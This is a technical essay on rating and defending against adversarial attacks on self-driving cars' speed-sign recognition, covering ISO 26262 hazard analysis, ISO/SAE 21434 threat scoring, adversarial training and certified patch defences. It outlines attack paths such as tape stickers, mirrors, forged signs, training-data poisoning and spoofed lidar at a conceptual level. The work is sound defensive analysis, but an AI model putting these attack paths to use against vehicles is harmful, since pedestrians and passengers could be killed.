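To decide how much effort a defence deserves, a manufacturer needs a risk rating as well as a list of published attacks. Engineers have two standard procedures for rating risk. Both can start from the same crash in the village street, but they measure different things. In hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262, engineers rate how badly a failure could hurt people in ordinary driving. In threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434, they rate the harm together with the effort an attacker would need.

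### Hazard analysis of the misread limit

The HARA team first defines the item, which is the system that performs a function for the whole vehicle. Here the function is to determine the speed limit and keep the car within it, so the item includes the camera, the classifier, the planner and the speed controller.

In a study of automated lane centring, NHTSA searched the item for hazards by applying seven guidewords to each function, including "loss of function", "not requested" and "more than intended". If a team applies "more than intended" to the speed limit, the limit becomes too high, and the hazard is that the car drives faster than the street allows. A hazard combined with a driving situation is a hazardous event, in this case a car doing 80 km/h in a 30 km/h zone where people cross the road. The team then rates the event on three scales.

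Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Stopping distances help to choose the class. If braking starts after a delay of t seconds and slows the car at a constant rate a, a car travelling at speed v stops after

v · t + v² / (2a).

With a one-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h, 28 metres from 50 km/h and 58 metres from 80 km/h. If a child steps into the road 30 metres ahead, the car stops with more than half the distance to spare from 30 km/h and just in time from 50 km/h, but from 80 km/h it is still travelling at about 71 km/h when it hits the child. A driverless car may react in less than a second, but braking alone takes 35 metres from 80 km/h, so it hits the child too, and the severity rating is S3.

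Exposure rates how often the car is in the situation where the failure would be dangerous, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Driving through built-up streets with pedestrians is E4 because most cars do it on most days.

Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. In the standard's guidance, C2 means that at least 90 per cent of drivers would normally avoid the harm. Accelerating gently, at 1.5 m/s², the car takes nearly six seconds and 100 metres to get from 50 to 80 km/h. An attentive driver has time to notice and brake, so C2 seems fair.

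The three classes together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorously the developers must work. The standard uses a table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

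| Car | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | C |
| Level 2, inattentive driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| Driverless | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |

The middle row follows NHTSA, which rated level 2 lane centring twice because drivers foreseeably misuse it. The agency cites one study in which distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others suggesting that a driver's attention takes about ten seconds to return to the road. In the village street, by the time a driver who needs ten seconds looks up, the car has reached 80 km/h and travelled almost 200 metres. A manufacturer that claims C2 therefore has to show that its driver monitoring works. A manufacturer confident in both the monitoring and the alert might argue for C1, which would lower the result to ASIL B.

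Moving from ASIL C to ASIL D is expensive. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that removing the supervising driver raises the requirements for existing parts. Brakes and controllers developed for a supervised car inherit a higher ASIL when a driverless system relies on them, and engineers have to analyse them again.

### Who may count as being in control

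Engineers disagree about whose reactions controllability should include. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* restricts it to the driver and excludes the vehicle's electronics. The definition NHTSA quotes from the standard covers "the persons involved", which could include a pedestrian who jumps aside.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that the existing classes assume an attentive driver and do not carry over directly to levels 4 and 5. It proposes replacing the driver's reaction with the system's own fallback capability and adding a rating of how well people outside the vehicle can predict its behaviour. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) rates controllability by what a minimal-risk manoeuvre, an automatic move to a safe condition, could achieve.

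These proposals suit a driverless car that loses a sensor and detects the loss. They work much less well for the misread sign, because the fallback does not start while the software treats 80 as a valid limit. Counting the fallback in the hazard analysis also lowers the ASIL that determines how carefully the company must build that fallback. NHTSA avoided this by leaving redundancy out of the hazard analysis and considering it only when writing the safety requirements. Under that approach, a map comparison that catches the false 80 is a way to meet ASIL D and does not lower the rating.

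### Why exposure ignores the attacker

A safety engineer may want to lower the exposure class because hardly anybody puts tape on road signs. With E1 instead of E4, the driverless car's sum falls from 10 to 7, which lowers its rating from ASIL D to ASIL A. The supervised car's rating falls below ASIL A, the lowest level on the scale.

That would be a mistake, because exposure measures how often the driving situation occurs, not how often the failure does. The ASIL determines how hard the developers must work to make the failure rare. If they assume at the start that it is rare, the ASIL will be too low to require that work.

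Exposure is commonly mistaken for the likelihood of the hazard occurring, as in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024). *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) applies the definition correctly but disputes the resulting rating. Its hazard analysis produced an ASIL C mainly because cars spend so much time on highways and city roads, and the paper argues that the rarity of the triggering malfunction should also count. The concern about cost is reasonable, but the argument that a failure is rare belongs in the evidence for the finished design.

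A HARA therefore does not include an attacker's effort, and an ASIL does not measure resistance to attack. ASIL D demands strong protection against faults such as a memory error that turns a correct 30 into an 80. NHTSA's study explicitly excludes perception failures in which no electronics malfunction. A computer can meet ASIL D while running a classifier that four strips of tape can fool. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, report a similar gap in hardware, where researchers have deliberately caused harmful faults in ASIL D microcontrollers that run every calculation twice and compare the results.

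### Threat analysis of the same event

A TARA of the altered sign goes through seven steps.

1. The team names the asset and the property it wants to protect, here the integrity of the speed limit that perception passes to the planner.
2. It describes a damage scenario, in which the car drives through the village at 80 and hits a pedestrian.
3. It describes a threat scenario, in which somebody makes the car use a false limit.
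4. It lists attack paths, the sequences of steps by which an attacker could bring this about. A computed sticker is one, a mirror that throws sunlight on the sign is another, and a break-in to the vehicle network is a third.
5. It rates the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe.
6. It rates the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high.
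7. It combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5 and decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

The two procedures overlap at step 5. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) notes that the safety impact scale corresponds to the severity scheme of ISO 26262. The stopping distances that justify S3 therefore also justify a severe impact rating, so the teams should need to agree on this only once.

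Controllability has no counterpart among these steps. To account for a supervising driver, the security team has to write a different damage scenario, perhaps one in which the driver brakes late and the injuries are serious but survivable. That might lower the impact rating from severe to major. If the feasibility rating is high, the standard's example matrix then gives a risk value of 4 instead of 5. The impact rating remains severe for a scenario with an inattentive driver.

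In step 7, the manufacturer could avoid the risk by never letting a sign alone raise the car's speed, or reduce the risk with technical measures. If it retains the risk because it assumes nobody will bother to attempt the attack, it has to record that reasoning as a cybersecurity claim, which it can then monitor.

### Scoring a sticker and a mirror

Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts can choose how to rate attack feasibility, and the standard's annex gives three example methods. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, adds points for five factors. A higher total means a harder attack.

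| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 |
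| Rating | 0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low |

Breier and Hou reproduce these values from the standard, but other publications print different ones. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), which works from the general IT standard ISO/IEC 18045, gives 10 points instead of 17 for up to six months, enough to move an attack by a whole class. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) makes clear that the numbers are only an example in an informative part of the standard, so a company may use its own. Anyone comparing two ratings should first check that they come from the same scale.

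Applying the points to the 30 sign requires assumptions about the attacker. Suppose the first attacker is an expert who rents the target model and needs up to a month to find a sticker that works. Someone who copies the attack has only the finished file and a colour printer. The mirror attack works only if the sun is at the right angle and somebody aims the beam as the car arrives.

| | Sticker, first attacker | Sticker, follower | Mirror, first attacker | Mirror, follower |
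|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 11 | 1 | 20 | 14 |
| Feasibility | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Risk value if impact is severe | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Two attacks give some support to the zeros for knowledge. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed speed limit signs designed without inside knowledge consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system. McAfee's strip of tape also needed no inside knowledge.

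The estimate of one month is harder to defend. Most published stickers failed on the recent cars that Wang and colleagues tested, so a manufacturer could reasonably argue that attacking its own car would take an expert half a year. That change alone adds 13 points and lowers the sticker's rating from high to low. If the attacker also needs to know the classifier's internals, another 11 points make the rating very low. With a month's work, public knowledge and some specialised equipment, the sum is 15 and the rating is medium, so the same sticker can receive any of the four ratings depending on the assumptions.

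Breier and Hou found the same spread for an electromagnetic attack on a vehicle computer. The attack's rating ranged from very low to high, depending on whether the attacker was the first or a follower and how freely the attacker could reach the component. They also cite industry critics who find the method inconsistent and report that analysts understand "window of opportunity" in very different ways.

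They rate the feasibility of a hardware attack for a follower unless evidence shows that each new unit needs fresh research, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and attack procedures spread in that time. They also don't treat a component as resistant until someone has produced the required evidence. Both rules transfer well to attacks on road signs. A manufacturer could then claim low feasibility only after experts had tried and failed to fool the actual camera.

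Recording the kind of evidence next to the score also helps. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes four levels for AI security research, from theory independent of any driving application to a vulnerability exploited in practice. The taped speed sign is well above the first level, since it made a real car begin to accelerate, but there is no known case at the fourth level.

### Methods that settle the answer in advance

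The other two example methods are quicker but nearly useless for this attack. The attack-vector method rates feasibility only by where the attacker has to be: high for network access, medium for adjacent access, low for local access and very low for physical access. If the team classifies a sticker as a physical attack, its feasibility is very low, and even a fatal outcome gets a risk value of only 2.

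The second method borrows the exploitability formula of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which multiplies four metrics:

E = 8.22 · V · C · P · U.

V stands for the attack vector, C for complexity, P for the privileges the attacker needs and U for user interaction. Breier and Hou show that a physical vector, which has a value of 0.20, keeps E at or below 0.91 whatever the other values are. Any E up to 1.05 counts as very low, so every physical attack falls in the lowest class.

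A sticker attack may not count as physical in this sense, because the attacker touches the sign but not the car. A team that classified it as adjacent would get medium feasibility under the attack-vector method and a risk value of 4. The choice between a risk value of 2 and 4 should not depend on this classification.

### A real 80 sign over the 30

Screwing a genuine-looking 80 sign over the 30 is an attack path that requires no computing. For the first attacker, it takes less time and expertise than the sticker, and no more of anything else. When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example uses the highest feasibility among them, so a harder path does not raise the rating.

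In Breier and Hou's terms, one path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors. They developed the idea for attacks on chips, but it also makes Gilmer's objection about easier sabotage more precise. For a driverless car, the forged sign dominates the first attacker's computed sticker as a way to cause the crash. As long as the forged sign works, making the classifier resist stickers barely changes the risk value, because the classifier will still read the forged 80 correctly.

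The argument holds only if the consequences are the same, but a sticker will probably stay up longer than a forged 80. None of the five factors measures how long an attack lasts once it is in place, so the team has to include this duration in the damage scenarios.

### The altered sign as a triggering condition

The SOTIF team treats the same sign as a triggering condition. It can reuse the severity and controllability ratings from the HARA, but instead of assigning an ASIL, it sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of dangerous events, and estimates whether the system meets it. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) describes the risk from functional insufficiencies in terms of severity of harm and probability of encountering the critical scenario. In this analysis, unlike in a HARA, the rarity of the altered sign affects the estimated risk.

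For accidental damage the estimate is a product:

rate of dangerous events = r · p · q,

where r is how often the car meets a defaced limit sign, p is the chance that it reads too high a limit, and q is the chance that nothing later in the system corrects the error. Suppose that a car meets one such sign every 1,000 kilometres and misreads one in 1,000 of them upwards. That gives one false limit per million kilometres. If the criterion allows one uncorrected error per ten million kilometres, the map check and the planner have to catch nine out of ten.

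An attacker changes each of these terms. At the sign he chose, r no longer depends on chance, and p is close to 1 if he tested the sticker on the same model. He can also choose a street where the map is out of date, which raises q. The SOTIF team can still use its method if it calculates twice, once with average values for wear and vandalism, and once with the worst pattern and the worst street the security team can find. The second calculation shows whether the car will drive at 80 when its camera is certainly wrong, but it doesn't give a rate.

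Even the first calculation is uncertain. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, it is practically impossible to identify every insufficiency with every triggering condition, and exposure data from human driving may not fit automated vehicles because they behave differently.

### Testing a published joint rating

Pavlitska and colleagues used their joint workflow to rate five weaknesses of neural networks: lack of robustness, lack of plausibility, poor generalisation, inefficiency and lack of explainability. A network generalises poorly when it fails on scenes unlike its training data, and it is inefficient when it needs so much computing power that its results arrive late. Lack of explainability hides the reasons for a wrong output.

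The threat analysis covered threats to sensor data, to the network's behaviour and to the outputs that perception passes on. In one scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. The analysis rated the impact high because a crash could result and the feasibility medium because the attacker needs physical proximity, which gave a high risk. It proposed physical robustness and adversarial training to reduce this risk. The hazard analysis gave lack of robustness the worst controllability class, C3.

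The high risk rating seems right for a driverless car, but the medium feasibility rating does not follow from a point score. An attacker can easily get close on a public road. In the speed sign scores, medium fits an expert with some special equipment, while someone using a finished design gets high and an attacker who needs the classifier's internals may get low. The paper also uses three levels where the standard has four, so its "high risk" does not correspond to a particular value between 1 and 5.

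The result can depend heavily on the rater's judgement. In *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) scored several dozen published camera attacks using the attack-potential factors. They rated most of the attacks with stickers and altered objects low or very low in feasibility, with a risk of 1 or 2. Many of these attacks required knowledge of the model's internals, which counted for 11 points against feasibility. Several attacks with projectors and lasers required no such knowledge and received a risk of 4 or 5. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues rated each attack as its inventors had carried it out, whereas Pavlitska and colleagues rated a general threat. Both approaches are defensible, but a manufacturer that copied one rating without its assumptions could either ignore stickers or put them at the top of its list.

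Kühr and colleagues also left out elapsed time because they thought it would distort the scores of attacks that exploit hardware. Each factor can only add points, so including elapsed time could only have made the attacks look harder. They measured the window of opportunity by the distance at which an attack's inventors had tested it, so a sticker that works from far away is rated as an easier attack than one that works only close up. This adaptation is sensible, but it doesn't account for whether an attacker can stand at the sign unobserved.

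Some of Pavlitska and colleagues' other ratings look weaker. They rate poisoning the training data as highly feasible because injection is easy. But an outsider who had to get into a manufacturer's private dataset might need a month, expert skills, confidential knowledge and a difficult window of opportunity, which adds up to 27 points, or very low feasibility. The attack is much easier if the company trains on images that anyone can upload, so the rating should state where the data come from. They rate the feasibility for unfamiliar objects as medium because such input is rare, but rarity only describes how often the input occurs, and an attacker can put a rare object on the road deliberately.

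They also treat controllability inconsistently. They rate lack of robustness as C3 because a vehicle of level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on, but they rate lack of plausibility as C2 because the driver may regain control. In a driverless car both should be C3, which would normally raise the ASIL for lack of plausibility by one level. Their finding that implausible outputs matter less for safety than for security depends partly on the C2 rating.

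### Mistakes that two correct procedures can produce

A feasibility rating describes how hard an attack is for somebody who tries it. It doesn't estimate how many people will try, but it is easily mistaken for a probability. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Bayesian Defense Graphs* (2019), for instance, writes risk as likelihood times impact. Feasibility classes are ranks, so the step from low to medium may not be the same size as the step from medium to high. An attacker who has completed every step of an attack path once can also use the result repeatedly. A team would miss this if it translated medium into 0.5, multiplied over a path with three medium steps, and concluded from the product, 0.125, that the attack is unlikely.

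Kühr and colleagues rate impact and feasibility from one to four, multiply the ratings and convert the product to a five-point scale. For a severe impact with very low feasibility, this gives a risk of 1, while the standard's example matrix gives 2. The multiplication puts a fatal but difficult attack in the same class as one that hurts nobody. A risk matrix also involves judgement, but a company can see each cell and decide whether to accept it.

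When the safety and security teams both rate the same event, they can also discount it twice for the same reason. For example, the safety team may lower the exposure rating because attacks are rare, and the security team may then retain the risk because attack feasibility is low. They can also count a defence twice, as when the safety team relies on the map check to improve controllability and the security team relies on it to reduce the impact. A shared entry for the hazardous event, with one severity rating and one list of assumed defences, makes these overlaps visible.

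The opposite failure is that nobody rates the event. Each of the three teams can point to the scope of its own standard and assume that another team is handling the taped sign. When NHTSA excluded perception failures, it noted that somebody must do the additional analysis. A project also needs to specify who will do it and where the result is recorded.

Teams also tend to overlook how far a printed design can spread. Dede and colleagues gave altered signs a low risk of spreading, which is right for one sticker on one pole. But the sticker's design is a file that people can print in any town, and it may work on every car that runs the same network.

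The five attack-potential factors do not measure this reach. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) uses DREAD, an older scheme that averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Adversarial visual input scores 3.8 and faking a sensor's identity scores 3.0. Most of this difference comes from the scores for affected users, which are 4 and 1. Without them, the averages would be 3.75 and 3.5. Averaging ranks has the same weakness as multiplying them, but scoring affected users at least makes the team consider the fleet.

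Breier and Hou ask, separately from feasibility, whether a successful attack on one vehicle extends to others, for example through a secret key that all units share. If it does and the impact is major or severe, they require test results from representative hardware and software before the team may claim that the component resists the attack. A supplier's description of its countermeasures does not count. A network shared by a whole fleet resembles such a key, so by the same reasoning a manufacturer could not rate the sticker attack as hard to carry out just because its supplier says the classifier is robust.

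## Choosing defences and where to put them

A manufacturer can defend against the taped 30 sign by changing the network that reads it or by changing what the rest of the car does with the reading. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, reviewed 237 papers and found that defences rarely extend beyond perception to planning or control. That is a pity, because a cautious planner can also limit the harm from a forged 80 sign, which a better network cannot.

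Anyone choosing a defence has to consider adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to beat it. Several of the newest defences have not yet been tested against such attacks.

### Training the network on attacks

In adversarial training, developers add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Yan and Yin write the method as two nested problems:

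minimise over θ the average of [ max over d ∈ D of L(f(x + d), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, L measures the error, and D is again the set of allowed changes. The inner step looks for the change that does the most damage to each picture. The outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the damaged pictures. Training takes longer, but the finished network runs as fast as before.

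Chen and colleagues retrained openpilot's distance-estimating network on a mixture of four attacks. For cars less than 20 metres away, the average error under the strongest attack fell from 34.45 to 5.84 metres. At 60 to 80 metres, however, even random noise made the retrained network underestimate distances by an average of 43 metres, compared with an average error of 0.14 metres before retraining. This could make a car using it brake for no reason.

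Training on one kind of attack also transfers poorly to others. A stop sign detector's score on a standard accuracy measure against the fast gradient sign method fell from 73 to 41 per cent after it was trained on images with printed stickers. Chen and colleagues used attack images prepared in advance, so even the good results don't show how the retrained networks would perform against an adaptive attacker.

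Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The most robust of them labelled 78.8 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and 62.1 per cent under attack. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255, far less than a strip of black tape does. None of the data sets consisted of traffic signs, so the loss of accuracy may well differ for a sign reader.

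*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a way of training small sign classifiers with the help of a larger model that handles both images and text. In a test on a real sign, the researchers stuck two printed bars on a 35 speed limit sign and photographed it from four distances up to 4.6 metres. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the specially trained versions did so in 12. This is a small sample, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work.

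### Cleaning and checking the picture

Another approach filters the network's input without changing the network. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks but keeps edges. Random resizing and padding disturb a pattern that the attacker computed for exact pixel positions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, such filters took about 20 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 centimetres. Randomisation cut the largest close-range error to 5.04 metres but made cars at 60 to 80 metres appear more than 20 metres too close.

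A diffusion model, which rebuilds a clean-looking picture from a damaged one, did about as well at close range, with an error of 4.98 metres. But it took one to two seconds per image, during which the car travels 14 to 28 metres and may pass the sign.

Filters can also look for the sticker itself and blank it out. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested eleven defences against 94 kinds of printed pattern that hide people from detectors. The best three defences raised the average detection score from 31 per cent to about 76 per cent, but adaptive attacks got past many of the eleven. For instance, one filter looks for unusually sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, and the attacker beat it by making the pattern smoother.

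The PAD defence held up well against adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes it hard for an attacker to optimise a pattern. This does not prove that PAD is secure, since a more patient attacker may succeed. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, so that version was too slow to run in a moving car.

A detector of abnormal inputs raises an alarm without changing the image. *AD²* (2026) describes one for attacks that use sound or electromagnetic waves to disturb the camera signal of an end-to-end driving system. The evaluation assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector. It also left open what the car should do after an alarm.

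In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use random numbers to generate several slightly different detectors for each frame and combine the results, so that an attacker has no fixed network to target. The strongest attacker they consider knows everything about the design except the random numbers. They report that the method outperformed five other defences and that, in simulation, the car still stopped at a stop sign with adversarial patches on it.

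Running several detectors takes more computing time. On a small vehicle computer, a single detector processed 66.9 frames a second, while a set of ten generated detectors processed 5.4. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a version that starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. This suits a stop sign that the detector loses halfway through the approach. The extra detectors would probably never start for a 30 sign that is read as 80 from the beginning, because the sign doesn't disappear.

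### What randomized smoothing guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the label. In randomized smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The label provably stays the same for every change smaller than the radius

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB is the probability that it gets the second most common. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared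 changes in pixel values.

Suppose that s is 0.5 and that the network labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies "30" and the remaining 10 per cent "80". Then

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

Suppose a sticker on the sign covers 20 by 20 pixels and shifts all three colour channels by 0.5. It changes 1,200 values, so its size is √(1,200 × 0.5²) ≈ 17.3, about 27 times the radius. The certificate doesn't cover the sticker, or even the same shift in a single pixel, which has a size of 0.87.

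More noise enlarges the radius, but with the same probabilities s would have to be about 13.5 to cover the sticker. Noise that strong would obscure a picture whose values run from 0 to 1. Yan and Yin also cite a theorem that no larger radius can be proved from these two probabilities alone. Smoothing is therefore a sound defence against faint changes to a digital image, but not against tape. In practice, the software has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability and requires many runs of the network.

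### Certified defences against stickers

Other certified defences assume an attack that resembles a sticker. The attacker can change the pixels in any way within one square of a given size, anywhere in the picture, but can't change anything outside it. PatchCleanser, a 2022 method, defends against such attacks by blanking out parts of the picture. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to 128-pixel-wide pictures of German traffic signs and allowed for a sticker of 20 by 20 pixels.

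1. The software lays a blank square, or mask, over the picture in each of 36 overlapping positions and classifies the result each time. Wherever the sticker is, at least one mask hides it completely.
2. If all 36 labels agree, the software returns that label.
3. If they disagree, the software takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds a second mask in every position. It returns a minority label only if the label survives every second mask. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

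Suppose the network reads the clean sign as 30 under every pair of masks. If a sticker produces a false 80 under a minority of the masks, adding a second mask that hides the sticker brings back the 30, so the method rejects the 80. If most of the masks give 80, the mask that hides the sticker gives a minority 30, which no second mask changes, so the method accepts it. The label is therefore 30 in either case. As *PatchDEMUX* (2025) points out for certified patch defences in general, even an attacker who knows the method can't get round it if the attack stays within the assumed limits.

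The condition is hard to meet for speed limits. There are 666 mask combinations to check, including single masks, and a mask over the middle of the sign can hide the digit that distinguishes 30 from 80. With ordinary training, Saxena and colleagues could certify at most 4.8 per cent of all test signs, and with the smaller of their two networks they could certify none of the 651 speed limit pictures. They then trained the networks on masked pictures, with the masks concentrated at the centre, and the certified share rose to 60.0 per cent for the better network.

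This defended network read 93.7 per cent of unaltered signs correctly, compared with 99.2 per cent for an ordinary, undefended network. When the researchers added computed stickers, the defended network read 85.7 per cent correctly and the ordinary one 76.6 per cent. They had designed these stickers against undefended networks, so 60.0 per cent is the safer figure to rely on. That figure covers 43 kinds of sign, and the rate for speed limits alone could be lower, because no training can recover digits that the masks hide entirely.

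The guarantee also covers only one small square, about 9 centimetres wide on a sign 60 centimetres across that fills the picture. The two bars on the 35 sign covered about 19 per cent of its surface and would have exceeded the limits on both size and number. Larger masks would cover larger stickers but hide more of the digits. *CertMask* (2025), a newer method of the same kind, uses squares of 1 to 3 per cent of the picture in its ImageNet tests, so small stickers are the norm in this research.

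A certificate also does not show that a particular reading by the car is right. Engineers compute it from clean test pictures whose labels they know, whereas the car sees a sign that somebody may already have altered. *MRCert* (2026) tries to issue certificates in that situation, but warns that if the network would misread even the clean sign, an attacker may obtain a wrong label with a valid-looking certificate.

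Certified defences have lagged behind for detectors, which must also find the object. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests with a single pattern, two certified methods scored 69 to 71 per cent, while the best uncertified ones reached 86 to 87. A manufacturer may prefer a method that only raises a warning. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies certified warnings, including on German traffic signs. When such a method flags a speed-limit sign, the car needs another source for the limit.

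### Checking the reading against time, maps and the road

The simplest check outside the network is to require consistent readings over time. Suppose a sticker makes the camera read 80 in 60 per cent of frames, independently in each frame. A majority vote over 25 frames would accept the false 80 in about 85 per cent of approaches. A rule requiring 23 matching frames out of 25 would accept it in fewer than one in a thousand. But if the camera reads a genuine 80 sign correctly in 95 per cent of frames, the stricter rule would also reject that sign about one time in eight, and the car would then drive more slowly than the limit allows.

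Real camera frames are not independent, so a sticker that fools the camera steadily from 40 metres to 10 metres passes both tests. The sign memory that Wang and colleagues observed has a similar weakness, because it keeps false readings as well as true ones. A car could reduce the danger by storing a lower speed limit immediately but a higher one only after many consistent readings.

A map gives the car a speed limit that tape on a sign cannot change. If the car always follows the lower of the mapped limit and the limit its camera reads, misreading a 30 sign as 80 has no effect where the map lists 30. Where the 30 zone is new and the map still lists 50, the same misreading leaves the car limited to 50. The rule requires map data and makes the car drive needlessly slowly wherever a limit has gone up since the last map update.

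Stored images can serve the same purpose. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Etim and Szefer that compares the live view with earlier images. It reportedly caught all the recent attacks on sign classification that it was tested against. A system like this must also recognise when the road authority has really changed the sign.

The planner can apply two further rules. The first allows a sign to lower the car's speed, but not to raise it without support from a second source, such as the map. The second limits the car's speed so that it can always stop within the distance it can see is clear. If a parked van leaves only 15 metres of clear view, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² may do at most 41 km/h, whatever speed the sign shows. Neither rule needs new hardware in a car that already has a map and can measure distances. However, the rules make journeys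 slower, and passengers will notice.

| Measure | Taped 30 that reads as 80 | Genuine-looking 80 over the 30 | 30 sign removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More robust classifier | Helps against some patterns | No help | No help |
| Agreement over many frames | Helps if the misreading flickers | No help | No help |
| Second camera with the same network | Little help | No help | No help |
| Lower of sign and map | Car keeps to the map's limit | Car keeps to the map's limit | Car keeps to the map's limit |
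| No increase on a sign alone | Car stays at 50 or below | Car stays at 50 or below | Car stays at 50 or below |
| Speed limited by clear view | Slows the car where the view is short | Slows the car where the view is short | Slows the car where the view is short |

The table favours the planner and the map, though largely by reasoning. Researchers have published far more measurements for classifiers than for these rules.

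### Common-cause failure

Safety engineers often protect a function by giving it two channels, such as a camera and a lidar. The chance that both are wrong is

P(A and B wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong, given that A is wrong).

If the channels fail independently, the last factor is B's own failure rate. A common-cause failure is a single event, such as heavy fog, that disables both channels. If an attacker has prepared one object to deceive both sensors, the last factor may be close to 1, and the factor before it may also be close to 1 at the place the attacker has chosen. The product of the two separate failure rates can therefore be correct for random faults without being a useful estimate of the risk at that place.

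Researchers have built such attacks. Gupta and Passerone report that Hallyburton and colleagues tested forged lidar data, consistent with the camera image, on three lidar-only systems and on five that combined camera and lidar data, using three different methods between them. Wei and colleagues designed a patch whose shape hid people from ordinary and infrared cameras at once. Such a patch would defeat a pedestrian detection system that relied on an infrared camera as an independent check on the ordinary one.

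The same problem arises inside a group of networks. Wu and colleagues found that random differences in their detectors' weights did not protect well enough against physical patches, because a patch damages features that all the detectors use. They therefore also transformed the input image differently for each detector.

A useful test of redundancy is whether any single act would mislead both channels. Tape on a sign doesn't affect the map unless the manufacturer updates the map from its own cars' sign readings. In that case, if the tape fools the fleet for long enough, the false 80 could end up in the map, and the camera and the map would then agree. The manufacturer can prevent this by accepting speed-limit increases only from the road authority or by having a person check them.

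### When one discipline's defence is another's hazard

Security teams usually isolate a compromised component. On an office network, this may interrupt some work. In a moving car, switching off the camera also means losing its detection of lane markings and pedestrians, and at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres every second without it. A driverless car has nobody to take over, and a supervising driver may not be ready to do so.

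Alarms will also be frequent if a single frame can trigger the response. At 30 frames a second, a detector that is wrong once in 10,000 frames raises a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. The response therefore has to be harmless enough to happen several times on an ordinary journey. If the alarm concerns a sign, for example, the car can ignore that sign and keep using the camera.

Filters that clean adversarial patches from images can cause harm themselves. In Zheng and colleagues' physical tests, PAD tended to mistake people for patches, and the detector then made wrong predictions. Erasing a pedestrian is more dangerous than leaving a sticker in the image. One solution is to give the cleaned image only to the sign reader and run pedestrian detection on the original, which requires a second pass through the network.

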